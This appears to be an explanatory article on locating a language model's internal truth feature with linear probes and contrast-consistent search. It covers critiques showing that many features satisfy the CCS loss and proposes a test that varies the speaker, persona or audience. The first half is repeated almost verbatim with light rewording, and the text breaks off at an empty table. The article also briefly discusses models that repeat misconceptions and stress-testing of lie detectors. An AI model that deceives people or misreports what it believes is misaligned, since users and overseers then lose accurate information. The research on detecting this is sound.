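# Finding a language model's truth feature by changing the speaker, persona or audience

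## Why a model may hold several features that look like truth

A large language model learns to predict text from enormous amounts of human writing, and in doing so picks up a good deal of information about the world. Its output is an unreliable guide to that information. A model that imitates human text can repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to earn good ratings from people can make errors that the raters miss. Since about 2022, several groups of researchers have therefore tried to read a model's estimate of the facts from its internal state instead. One obstacle is that the internal state may contain several signals that resemble such an estimate. Some may track the beliefs of a particular person or of people in general, which are correct on most everyday questions.

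### Activations, features and probes

The claim "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false, but many people believe it. A language model processes the sentence in short pieces, and at every layer it computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for each piece. Each list is also a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, which is why researchers in this area talk about directions.

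A feature is a property of the input that one can read from the activations. Whether the text is in English is a feature, and so, perhaps, is whether the claim holds. Often a feature corresponds to a direction: the further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the property applies. To read a feature, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. The usual probe is linear:

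$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the activations on text $x$, $\theta$ is a list of weights that picks out a direction, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training is simple with labels, because researchers can collect activations for a few hundred claims labeled true or false and adjust $\theta$ and $b$ until the outputs match the labels.

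It is harder to tell what the resulting probe measures. A probe for truth and a probe for popular belief both give a value near 1 on "Paris is the capital of France". On the Great Wall claim, the popular-belief probe should still give a value near 1, but the truth probe should give a value near 0. If all the training claims were like the Paris one, the probe could have learned either property, because both fit the labels. A candidate is a feature that has behaved like truth on every check so far. The truth feature, if the model has one, is the candidate that represents the model's own estimate of whether a claim is true.

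There are reasons to expect both kinds of feature. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) explains how a truth feature could arise in a toy setting where each training example contains two statements. The statements are randomly either both accurate or both corrupted, which mimics the tendency of real speakers to be consistently reliable or unreliable. A network that can tell from the first statement whether the example is accurate can better predict the second, so training favours computing this distinction. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) starts from the same tendency. It treats training text as the work of many agents, each with beliefs and a style, and supposes that truthful agents share a persona. If so, information about who believes what also helps prediction. The paper leaves open whether the truthful persona represents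 truth or only surface signs of truthful writing.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides some direct evidence of separate features, since its probe for what a past era believed is almost at right angles to the truth probe. Treating truth as a single direction may also be a simplification. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that truth-related variation in the activations spreads over two dimensions once the data include negated statements.

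### Contrast-consistent search

Labels limit a probe to questions that people can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. If a claim is true, its negation is false. The paper's idea was that few features other than truth have this logical structure, so CCS looks for a direction that has it.

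It begins with contrast pairs. For each yes/no question $q_i$, the researchers write one text that answers "Yes", $x_i^+$, and one that answers "No", $x_i^-$, so exactly one of the two is right. In the running example, the texts are "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record its activations.

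The researchers then normalize the activations. The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, and a probe that only detects "Yes" would look perfectly consistent while carrying no information about the Moon. So the researchers average the activations over all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each text's activations, then do the same for the "No" texts. After that, the two groups no longer form separate clusters.

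Training then searches for a probe with a low loss, a number that measures how badly the probe violates the desired structure. The loss has two terms for each question. The consistency term is

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2$$

and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so there is also a confidence term:

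$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The confidence term is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero. This term would be useless on its own because a probe could assign both texts a probability of 0, but the consistency term penalizes that. CCS minimizes the sum of the two terms, averaged over all questions.

Suppose a probe gives 0.1 to the "Yes" text about the Great Wall and 0.8 to the "No" text. The consistency term is $(0.1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence term is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and the loss on this question is 0.02. CCS then averages the two estimates of "Yes" to get $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15$. Since this is below 0.5, it answers "No".

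The method does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that reverses every answer has the same loss. Burns and colleagues used whichever orientation scored better on the test set, and sketched a way to choose the orientation without labels by using conjunctions of claims.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of those datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for a calibrated version of asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, prompts that opened with wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of the direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like a gap between what the model outputs and what its activations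 contain. But the prompts had little effect on most of the models, and a footnote reports that opening with correctly answered questions had similar effects, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

### What negation consistency leaves open

Truth satisfies negation consistency. So, unfortunately, does almost everything else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this in a few lines. Let $h$ be any rule whatever that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might be "most people would answer yes", or "a medieval monk would answer yes", or "the question contains the letter z". Define a probe by

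$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

With these values, the consistency term of the loss becomes $[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term becomes $\min\{h(q_i), 1 - h(q_i)\}^2$, which is also 0 because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1. The averaged answer is $h(q_i)$. This proves their Theorem 1, which says that for every yes/no feature of the questions there is a probe with zero loss whose averaged answer is exactly that feature.

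Probes with imperfect scores have the same problem, because swapping $p(x_i^+)$ and $p(x_i^-)$ changes neither term of the loss. Suppose a probe gives 0.1 to the "Yes" text about the Great Wall and 0.8 to the "No" text. Swapping these scores leaves the loss at 0.02 but moves the averaged answer from 0.15 to 0.85. The swap can be made on any subset of the questions. Making it on exactly those where popular opinion is wrong turns a truth probe into a popular-belief probe with the same loss.

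Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem proves only that such probes exist, not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. A defender of CCS could therefore argue that many features can satisfy the loss, but truth happens to be the easiest one to find in real activations.

Their experiments count against relying on that. They used a sentiment task based on film reviews and added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Label-free methods applied to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, classified sentiment well on the unaltered prompts but only at chance with the added words. Two standard clustering methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and CCS did so perfectly on a substantial share of its 50 random starts. The result was similar when the prompt included the opinion of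 a character called Alice. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with further training to follow instructions, was less affected by the added words.

Normalization did not prevent this because it removes only the average effect of "Yes" and of "No". The probe in Theorem 1 depends on whether the answer word and the stray word match up in a certain way, and subtracting the two averages leaves that relationship intact. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as removing the most prominent difference within a contrast pair and assuming that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

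The consistency loss may contribute little to CCS's accuracy. In the original experiments, a method that ignores consistency and takes the direction of greatest variation among the contrast pairs reached 70.1%, about a point below CCS. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that probing methods of this kind are unlikely to succeed for conceptual reasons, even if language models do have beliefs.

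### How many candidates are there?

Collin Burns had already conceded part of this in an essay accompanying the CCS paper. He wrote that the results do not show how to distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. He treated CCS as a way to produce candidate features, and set out a plan for choosing among them.

The plan depends on the model having few truth-like features. Burns conjectured that a model consistently represents only a handful, because only a handful are useful on a question picked at random. Whether a statement is true and whether a human would think it true plausibly qualify, but whether Bill Gates would think it true doesn't, unless the prompt mentions him. If there are only a few such features, researchers can list them by finding one direction with a low loss, searching for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continuing until they find no more. If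 the model's own estimate of what is true is on the list, the remaining step is to identify which one it is.

Burns measured in bits the information still needed to pick out the truth feature. One bit is enough to choose between two candidates, and three bits are enough for eight. He usually imagined needing one to three bits at this stage, and thought that even needing ten, enough for 1,024 candidates, would not make much difference. He hoped to get this information from further properties of truth that need no labels.

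The proviso about the list matters because Burns guessed in 2022 that the models of the time might have a feature for roughly "what a human would say is true" but no separate feature for truth. He expected models that know more than people do to have a separate one. He argued that a good predictor, given a prompt full of very hard questions with correct answers, should continue with correct answers, and that tracking truth would help it do so. This is a forecast about how training works out, and a person could reject it while accepting every other step of the plan.

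Most of the published disagreement is about whether truth-like features are few. Farquhar and colleagues cite Huben's suspicion that skill at role-play would produce many of them, and they agree. They argue that representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict Internet text, and that language models can represent a very large number of features. A simulated believer also usually accepts a claim and rejects its negation, so adding more logical constraints to the loss would remove the "Banana" and "Shed" features but leave the simulated believers in place.

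Suppose, as an artificial example, that a model stored $d$ unrelated facts, each along its own axis, and represented the negation of a fact by the opposite point on that axis. Then any direction that assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to each axis is perfectly negation-consistent. There are $2^d$ such directions, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$ for 300 facts, and only one of them gets every fact right. Real activations are unlikely to be this tidy, but a model might well group its facts into blocks, such as claims about climate or claims that one party accepts, and a probe can combine those blocks with any choice of signs.

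I think most of these directions are accidents of geometry, and that the model computes and uses far fewer features, a number limited by its size. But the accidental directions score just as well on the CCS loss, so someone who has only that loss can't tell them apart from the features the model uses.

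## Why a model may hold several features that look like truth

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, and it picks up a good deal of information about the world from the enormous amount of human writing it is trained on. Its output doesn't reliably reflect that information. A model that imitates human text can repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to earn good ratings from people can make errors that the raters miss. Since about 2022, several groups of researchers have therefore tried to read a model's estimate of the facts from its internal state instead of its output. One obstacle is that the internal state may contain several signals that resemble such an estimate. Some may track the beliefs of a particular person or of people in general, and those beliefs are correct on most everyday questions.

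### Activations, features and probes

The claim "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is false, but many people believe it. A language model processes the sentence in short pieces, and at each layer it computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for each piece. These numbers can be treated as a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, which is why researchers in this area talk about directions.

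A feature is a property of the input that one can read from the activations. Whether the text is in English is a feature, and so, perhaps, is whether the claim holds. Often a feature corresponds to a direction: the further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the property applies. To read a feature, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as its input. The usual probe is linear:

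$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\phi(x)$ stands for the activations on text $x$, $\theta$ is a list of weights that defines a direction, $b$ is an offset, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training is simple when the claims are labeled. Researchers collect activations for a set of true and false claims and adjust $\theta$ and $b$ until the outputs match the labels.

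It is harder to say what the resulting probe measures. On "Paris is the capital of France", a probe for truth and a probe for popular belief both give a value near 1. On the Great Wall claim, the truth probe should give a value near 0 and the popular-belief probe a value near 1. If all the training claims were like the Paris one, either property would have fitted the labels. A feature is a candidate if it has behaved like truth on every check so far. The truth feature, if the model has one, is the candidate that represents the model's own estimate of whether the claim is true in the real world.

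Two papers give reasons to expect both kinds of feature. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) explains how a truth feature could arise in a toy setting where each training example contains two statements. The statements in each example are randomly made either both accurate or both corrupted, which mimics the tendency of real speakers to be consistently reliable or unreliable. A network predicts the second statement better if it has already worked out which kind of example it faces, so training favours computing this. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) starts from the same tendency. It treats training text as the work of many agents, each with beliefs and a style, and supposes that truthful agents share a persona. If so, information about who believes what also helps prediction. The paper leaves open whether the truthful persona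 represents truth or only surface marks of truthful writing.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides some direct evidence of separate features, as a probe for what a past era believed lies almost at right angles to the truth probe. A single truth direction may also be a simplification, since *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that truth-related variation in the activations spreads over two dimensions once the data include negated statements.

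### Contrast-consistent search

Labels limit a probe to questions that people can answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. If a claim is true, its negation is false, and their idea was that few features other than truth have this logical structure. CCS looks for a direction that has it.

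The method begins with contrast pairs. For each yes/no question $q_i$, the researchers write one text that answers "Yes", $x_i^+$, and one that answers "No", $x_i^-$. In the running example, the pair is "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon? Yes" and the same question followed by "No". Exactly one text in each pair is right. The researchers record the model's activations on both.

The researchers then normalize the activations. The two texts differ most obviously in their last word, and a probe that only detects "Yes" would look perfectly consistent while carrying no information about the Moon. So the researchers average the activations over all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them, then do the same for the "No" texts. After that, the two groups no longer form separate clusters.

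Training then searches for a probe with a low loss, a number that measures how badly the probe violates the desired structure. The loss has two terms for each question. The consistency term is

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\right]^2$$

and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving 0.5 to everything, so there is also a confidence term:

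$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2$$

The confidence term is zero only when one of the two probabilities is zero. It would be useless by itself, since a probe could minimize it by giving 0 to both texts, but the consistency term penalizes that. CCS minimizes the sum of the two terms, averaged over all questions.

Suppose a probe gives 0.1 to the "Yes" text about the Great Wall and 0.8 to the "No" text. The consistency term is $(0.1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.01$, the confidence term is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and the loss on this question is 0.02. CCS then averages the two estimates of "Yes", $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15$, and answers "No" because the average is below 0.5.

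The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues chose the orientation that scored better on the test set, and sketched a way to choose it without labels by using conjunctions of claims.

They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on most of those datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for a calibrated version of asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Prompts that opened with wrongly answered questions had little effect on most of the models. In UnifiedQA, however, they cut the accuracy of the direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This looks like a gap between what the model outputs and what its activations contain, but the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since a footnote reports that openings with *correct* answers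 had similar effects.

### What negation consistency leaves open

Truth satisfies negation consistency, but so does a great deal else. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this in a few lines. Let $h$ be any rule whatever that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It might be "most people would answer yes", or "a medieval monk would answer yes", or "the question contains the letter z". Define a probe by

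$$p(x_i^+) = h(q_i), \qquad p(x_i^-) = 1 - h(q_i).$$

With these values, the consistency term of the loss becomes $[h(q_i) - (1 - (1 - h(q_i)))]^2 = 0$. The confidence term becomes $\min\{h(q_i), 1 - h(q_i)\}^2$, which is also 0 because $h(q_i)$ is either 0 or 1. The averaged answer is $h(q_i)$. So for every yes/no feature of the questions, there is a probe that has zero loss and reports exactly that feature (their Theorem 1).

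Probes with imperfect scores have the same problem, because swapping $p(x_i^+)$ and $p(x_i^-)$ changes neither term of the loss. If a probe gives 0.1 to the "Yes" text about the Great Wall and 0.8 to the "No" text, swapping the two scores leaves the loss at 0.02 but moves the averaged answer from 0.15 to 0.85. The same swap works on any subset of the questions. For example, swapping the scores on exactly the questions where popular opinion is wrong turns a truth probe into a popular-belief probe with the same loss.

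Farquhar and colleagues note that the theorem proves only that such probes exist, not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. A defender of CCS could therefore accept that the loss permits other features but argue that truth happens to be the easiest one to find in real activations.

Their experiments count against relying on that. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts in a film-review sentiment task, and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Label-free methods applied to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classified sentiment well on the original prompts but only at chance on the altered ones. Two simpler methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and CCS did so perfectly on many of its 50 random starts. The team got a similar result when the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had further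 training to follow instructions, was less affected by the added words.

Normalization did not prevent this because it removes only the average effect of "Yes" and of "No". The probe in Theorem 1 depends on whether the answer word and the stray word match up in a certain way, and subtracting the two averages does not remove that information. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes CCS as removing the most prominent difference within a contrast pair and assuming that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

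The consistency loss may contribute little to CCS's accuracy. In the original experiments, a method that ignores consistency and takes the direction of greatest variation among the contrast pairs reached 70.1%, about a point below CCS. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that probing methods of this kind are unlikely to succeed for conceptual reasons, even if language models have beliefs.

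### How many candidates are there?

In an essay accompanying the CCS paper, Collin Burns had already conceded that the results do not show how to distinguish what a model believes from what a human would say. He treated CCS as a way of producing candidates and set out a plan for choosing among them.

Finding the model's own estimate of what is true is easier if the model has few truth-like features. Burns conjectured that a model consistently represents only a handful, because only a handful are useful on a question picked at random. These plausibly include "is this true?" and "would a human think this true?", but not "would Bill Gates think this true?" unless the prompt mentions him. If there are only a few, researchers can list them by finding one direction with a low loss, then repeatedly searching for others that are uncorrelated with those already found, until they find no more. If the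 model's own estimate is on the list, they then only have to identify which one it is.

Burns measured in bits how much information was still needed to pick out the truth feature. One bit chooses between two candidates, and three bits choose among eight. He usually imagined needing one to three bits at this stage, and thought that even ten, enough for 1,024 candidates, would not make much difference. He hoped to get these bits from further properties of truth that need no labels.

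The proviso about the list matters because Burns guessed in 2022 that the models of the time might have a feature for roughly "what a human would say is true" and no separate feature for truth. He expected models that know more than people do to have such a feature. He argued that a good predictor, given a prompt full of very hard questions with correct answers, should continue with correct answers, and that tracking truth would help it do so. This is a forecast about how training will turn out, and a person could reject it while accepting every other step of the plan.

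Most of the published disagreement is about whether a model has only a few truth-like features. Huben, whom Farquhar and colleagues cite, suspected that skill at role-play could produce many. Farquhar and colleagues agree. They argue that representing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict Internet text, and that language models can represent a great many features. Simulated believers are also usually consistent, in that they reject the negation of any claim they accept. Adding more logical constraints to the loss would probably remove the "Banana" and "Shed" features but leave the features for simulated believers.

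Suppose, as an artificial example, that a model stored $d$ unrelated facts, each along its own axis, and represented the negation of a fact by the opposite point on that axis. Then any direction that assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to each axis is perfectly negation-consistent. There are $2^d$ such directions, which for 300 facts is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and only one of them gets every fact right. Real activations are unlikely to be this tidy, but a model might well group its facts in blocks, such as claims about climate or claims that one party accepts, and a probe can combine those blocks with any signs.

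Most of these directions seem to be accidents of geometry. The model probably computes and uses far fewer features, because its size limits their number. But the accidental directions score just as well on the CCS loss, so that loss alone can't distinguish them from features the model uses.

Nobody has counted these features well enough to settle the matter. Farquhar's team looked for cases where CCS picked up the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. That result fits Burns's view, but it could also mean the experiment was difficult. Researchers have since developed other label-free methods. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, including Burns, reports results competitive with training on human labels, including on a test of common misconceptions. But *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*,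 by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), reports that none of the existing or new techniques tested coped reliably with all three of the realistic difficulties it examined.

### Choosing by changing the speaker

Checking candidate features against known answers rules out many of them, including popular belief, which is wrong about the Great Wall. But this check cannot separate truth from what a well-informed human believes, because well-informed humans supplied the known answers. Both features match every correct label, so they can differ only on claims that people cannot check, and nobody has labels for those. More labels of the same kind would not help, and if some contain expert mistakes, the informed-human feature may match the labels better than the truth feature does. Farquhar and colleagues add that there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what the model knows, as opposed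 to what its examiners know.

The speaker test is another way to try to supply some of the missing bits of information. A researcher presents the same claim many times, changing only who asserts it, which character the model plays, or whom the model addresses, and records each candidate feature's value every time. The researcher then discards the candidates whose values change across these versions and keeps one that stays fixed while still scoring true claims above false ones.

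Suppose a tour guide says that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and an astronaut says that it isn't. A feature that tracks the current speaker's belief is high for the guide and low for the astronaut, so the test removes it. A feature for popular belief is steady but inaccurate, because it stays high in both cases even though the claim is false. A truth feature should stay low in both. One pass of the test could remove the belief features of thousands of simulated speakers, so Burns's list does not need to be short, although someone still has to find the candidates or build the requirement into the search.

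This method assumes that belief features change with the speaker and that truth features do not. It also cannot rule out a feature that tracks the beliefs of someone who stays the same whoever is speaking and is right about everything we can check, such as an idealized human with all the evidence.

The ideas behind the speaker test have already been published. Burns and colleagues suggested adding more consistency constraints to CCS. To separate a model's beliefs from human ones, Burns worked out a constraint that compares how confident the candidate features are on questions too hard for people. EleutherAI, a research group, came closer to the speaker test with a successor to CCS that treats paraphrase invariance as a property of truth, so a claim should get roughly the same score however it is worded. The speaker test likewise requires a claim to get roughly the same score whoever says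 it.

Two other designs test whether a probe still works when the character changes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models trained to make errors when the name Bob appears in the prompt, and checks whether probes still recover the right answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the stance its ordinary assistant persona takes consistently when it has no incentive to lie, and tests whether probes recover that stance while the model plays a persona that denies the facts. Both papers evaluate probes that were already chosen. Literature searches up to October 2026 found no paper that uses steadiness across speakers as the rule for choosing among candidates, although the parts of that rule have been published.

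## How to run the test: claims, speakers, scores and a worked example

The speaker test gives every candidate two scores. Truth separation, T, is how much higher the candidate scores true claims than false ones, averaged over speakers. Believer sensitivity, B, is how much its score for the same claim rises when the speaker endorses the claim rather than rejects it. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose claims so that each speaker believes some truths and some falsehoods.
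2. Choose what to vary: who asserts the claim, which character the model plays, or whom the model addresses.
3. Fix the point in the text at which to read the candidate.
4. Calibrate each candidate so that clear falsehoods average 0 and clear truths average 1.
5. Compute T and B.
6. Keep the candidates with a high T and a low B.

### Choosing the claims

Most speakers endorse true claims about everyday facts and reject false ones, so a feature that tracks what the speaker endorses looks just like one that tracks truth. The researcher therefore needs four groups of claims for each speaker: true claims the speaker endorses, true claims the speaker rejects, false claims the speaker endorses and false claims the speaker rejects.

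The simplest way to fill the four groups is to assign opinions at random, as Farquhar and colleagues did in their experiment with Alice. Their prompt introduced her as an expert on film reviews, then randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". They scored each classifier twice, against the real sentiment and against Alice's opinion. Since her opinion was unrelated to the review, a classifier that tracked one could not score well on the other.

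Random assignment works with any claim, and the prompt states explicitly what the speaker believes. But the setup is artificial, so a candidate might respond to the words "thinks it is positive" without representing anybody's belief, much as the label-free methods responded to "Banana".

The alternative is to use speakers whose opinions the model learned about in training. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Sturgeon, Africa and Black, provides a template. Its main set of characters has ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic types, such as an Athenian chronicler, whose views come from their era rather than from a biography. The researchers used a language model to write 120 statements per category for each character, half about the character's own field and half about the general knowledge of the time. The first three columns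 of the table below follow their design, and the last shows how each category could serve in the speaker test.

| Category | True today? | Would the character endorse it? | Use in the speaker test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | Yes | Yes | Truth, endorsed |
| Era-disbelieved | Yes | No | Truth, rejected |
| Era-believed | No | Yes | Falsehood, endorsed |
| Era-false | No | No | Falsehood, rejected |
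| Modern-true | Yes | No, or has no view | Separate check, left out of B |
| Modern-false | No | No, or has no view | Separate check, left out of B |
| Time-independent | Yes | Yes | Clear truths for calibration |
| Egregiously-false | No | No | Clear falsehoods for calibration |

For Darwin, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is an era-believed statement. A statement about DNA belongs in one of the modern categories. It should stay out of B because Darwin had never heard of DNA, so he could neither endorse nor reject the statement.

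The statements are plain assertions of under 30 words, with no hedging or first person. The instructions also ruled out openings such as "people believed that", which can turn a false claim into a true statement, as in "People believed that light travels through the aether".

The template needs two changes before it can measure B. The first is to match the era-disbelieved statements to the era-true ones by topic. Sturgeon and colleagues matched only the era-believed and era-false statements, so a difference between the other two groups could come from the subject matter. The second is to score the same sentence under a character who believes it and one who rejects it, such as the aether sentence under Darwin and then under a physicist of the 1950s. Their main measure compares different sentences. It takes the change in score when the model adopts the character, and subtracts the change for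 era-false statements from the change for era-believed ones. This approximates B for falsehoods if, apart from the effect of endorsement, adopting the character changes both sets of scores equally.

The claims should be ones the model is likely to have learned, since a low score on an obscure truth might only show that the model hasn't learned it. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses simple, unambiguous statements in its main datasets for this reason. It also includes negated sentences, in which the likely text is often false. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France a higher probability than any other country, though France makes the sentence false. Across the negated sentences about cities, the correlation between a sentence's truth and the probability the model assigned to its text was −0.63. A candidate that tracks how likely the text is could get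 a high T on a set without negations.

The set also needs misconceptions, such as the one about the Great Wall, and truths that most people doubt. It should cover several subjects too. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a hypothesis by Ying and colleagues that truth directions range from general to domain-specific. If so, a candidate could pass on geography and fail on medicine.

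### Attribution, persona or audience

A researcher can present the Great Wall claim as the tour guide's opinion, have the model play the tour guide, or tell the model that it is talking to the tour guide. These methods involve different people's beliefs, so each can reveal a belief feature that the others miss.

With attribution, the model's role stays the same and the belief belongs to someone mentioned in the text. This method takes the least work and is the easiest to randomize. With a persona, the character's beliefs also determine what the model is likely to output, so a high B could mean that the candidate tracks the answer the model is about to give. With an audience, the model keeps its usual role but the prompt describes a listener, so the candidate could track what that listener would accept. A low B under attribution is only weak evidence of a low B under the other two methods,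 so the researcher should compute B separately for each and require all three values to be low.

Some ways of giving a model a persona are also stronger than others. Sturgeon and colleagues used four: a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), up to 32 biographical questions and answers, fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and a longer training procedure that also teaches the character's outlook. Before interpreting the probe scores, they checked whether the model had adopted the character by asking it for its name, birthplace, era and so on. The system prompt worked every time, but even 32 biographical facts worked only about half the time. Without this check, a low B might mean only that the model ignored the persona.

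Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a direction that represented truth before training may have rotated. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model and also applied the original one. The original probe suits the speaker test better because a retrained probe is a new candidate for the truth direction. If the original probe fails and the retrained one does not, rotation may be the cause, so it makes sense to report both results.

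Audience experiments often let the user state an opinion, which needs careful wording. "You're wrong, it's Canberra" both disagrees with the model and supplies an answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the two by using messages that only disagreed, only stated an answer, or did both. The models changed their answers mainly when the message contained an answer. Disagreement alone almost never led them to correct an error, though it made some correct answers unstable. A researcher who varies the disagreement and the answer together cannot tell whether a candidate responds to the user's belief or to the extra words "it's Canberra".

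### Where to read the candidate

In most current language models, the activations at each token (a word or part of a word) depend only on the text up to that point, so the speaker must come before the claim. In "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, says the guide", the activations on the claim are the same whoever the speaker is. Every candidate measured on the claim would have a B of zero, even one that tracks only the speaker's beliefs.

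The claim also has to stand as its own sentence. "The guide believes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is true if the guide does believe it, and a truth feature read at the end of that sentence should be high. A researcher who took it for a score of the claim about the Wall would wrongly conclude that the truth feature follows the guide. A template like this avoids the problem:

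> A tour guide considers the next statement true. The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

To make the guide reject the claim, the researcher changes only the word "true" to "false". The researcher reads the activations at the final full stop in both versions.

Marks and Tegmark found some evidence for reading activations at the end of a statement. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending in the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", then replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". They measured how far each replacement moved the model's verdict towards "TRUE". Replacing the activations at the statement's last word or its full stop had a large effect, which suggests that these activations carry information about the whole statement. They preferred the full stop because activations at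 the last word sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that those ending in "China" appeared together whether or not they were true.

Text after the claim can make a probe less accurate. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on two 8-billion-parameter models. The probes transferred well to short conversations that ended with the true or false statement, but poorly to longer ones in which small talk followed it. Transfer improved greatly when every conversation ended with the same request to look for lies. An unrelated request to count letters also helped somewhat, so part of the benefit came from making the endings alike. A researcher who needs text after the claim should use identical text for every speaker.

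### Calibration and the two scores

Different candidates have different raw scales. One might run from −2 to 3 and another from 0 to 40, so their raw changes are not comparable. Let $z(c,a)$ be the raw value of a candidate on claim $c$ under speaker $a$, that is, the position of the activations along the candidate's direction. Let $\mu_F$ and $\mu_T$ be its average values on clear falsehoods and clear truths, in the same template but with a neutral speaker. The calibrated score is

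$$s(c,a) = \frac{z(c,a) - \mu_F}{\mu_T - \mu_F}.$$

If clear falsehoods average −2 and clear truths average 3, a raw value of 1 becomes $(1+2)/5 = 0.6$. The result is not a probability and can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

Sturgeon and colleagues used this scale to compare models. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, instead scaled their probes to have equal variance on claims without context. This method needs no labels, but it gives a meaningless candidate the same spread as a good one.

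The test should not reuse the calibration claims, because T would then equal 1 for a neutral speaker by construction. The researcher should also set the scale only once. If a candidate separates truths from falsehoods well under a neutral speaker but hardly at all under Darwin, recalibrating it for Darwin would stretch the small difference back to a full unit and hide the failure.

The two scores are then

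$$T = \operatorname*{mean}_{c\ \text{true},\ a} s(c,a) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{c\ \text{false},\ a} s(c,a)$$

$$B = \operatorname*{mean}_{c}\Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{a\ \text{endorses}\ c} s(c,a) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{a\ \text{rejects}\ c} s(c,a)\Big]$$

B compares each claim only with itself, between speakers who endorse it and speakers who reject it, so every claim needs at least one of each. If a claim is unusually long or unusually plausible to the model, this affects both sides equally and cancels out.

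### A worked example with invented numbers

This example uses two true claims, "Lightning can strike the same place twice" and "Water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain", and two false ones, "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia". In the prompts, the tour guide accepts the claims about lightning and the Great Wall and rejects the other two, while the astronaut holds the opposite opinion on all four. Each speaker is then right about half the claims, and each claim is endorsed once and rejected once.

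A researcher scores three candidates on the eight combinations and averages within each group. All the numbers are made up.

| | Truth, endorsed | Truth, rejected | Falsehood, endorsed | Falsehood, rejected | T | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
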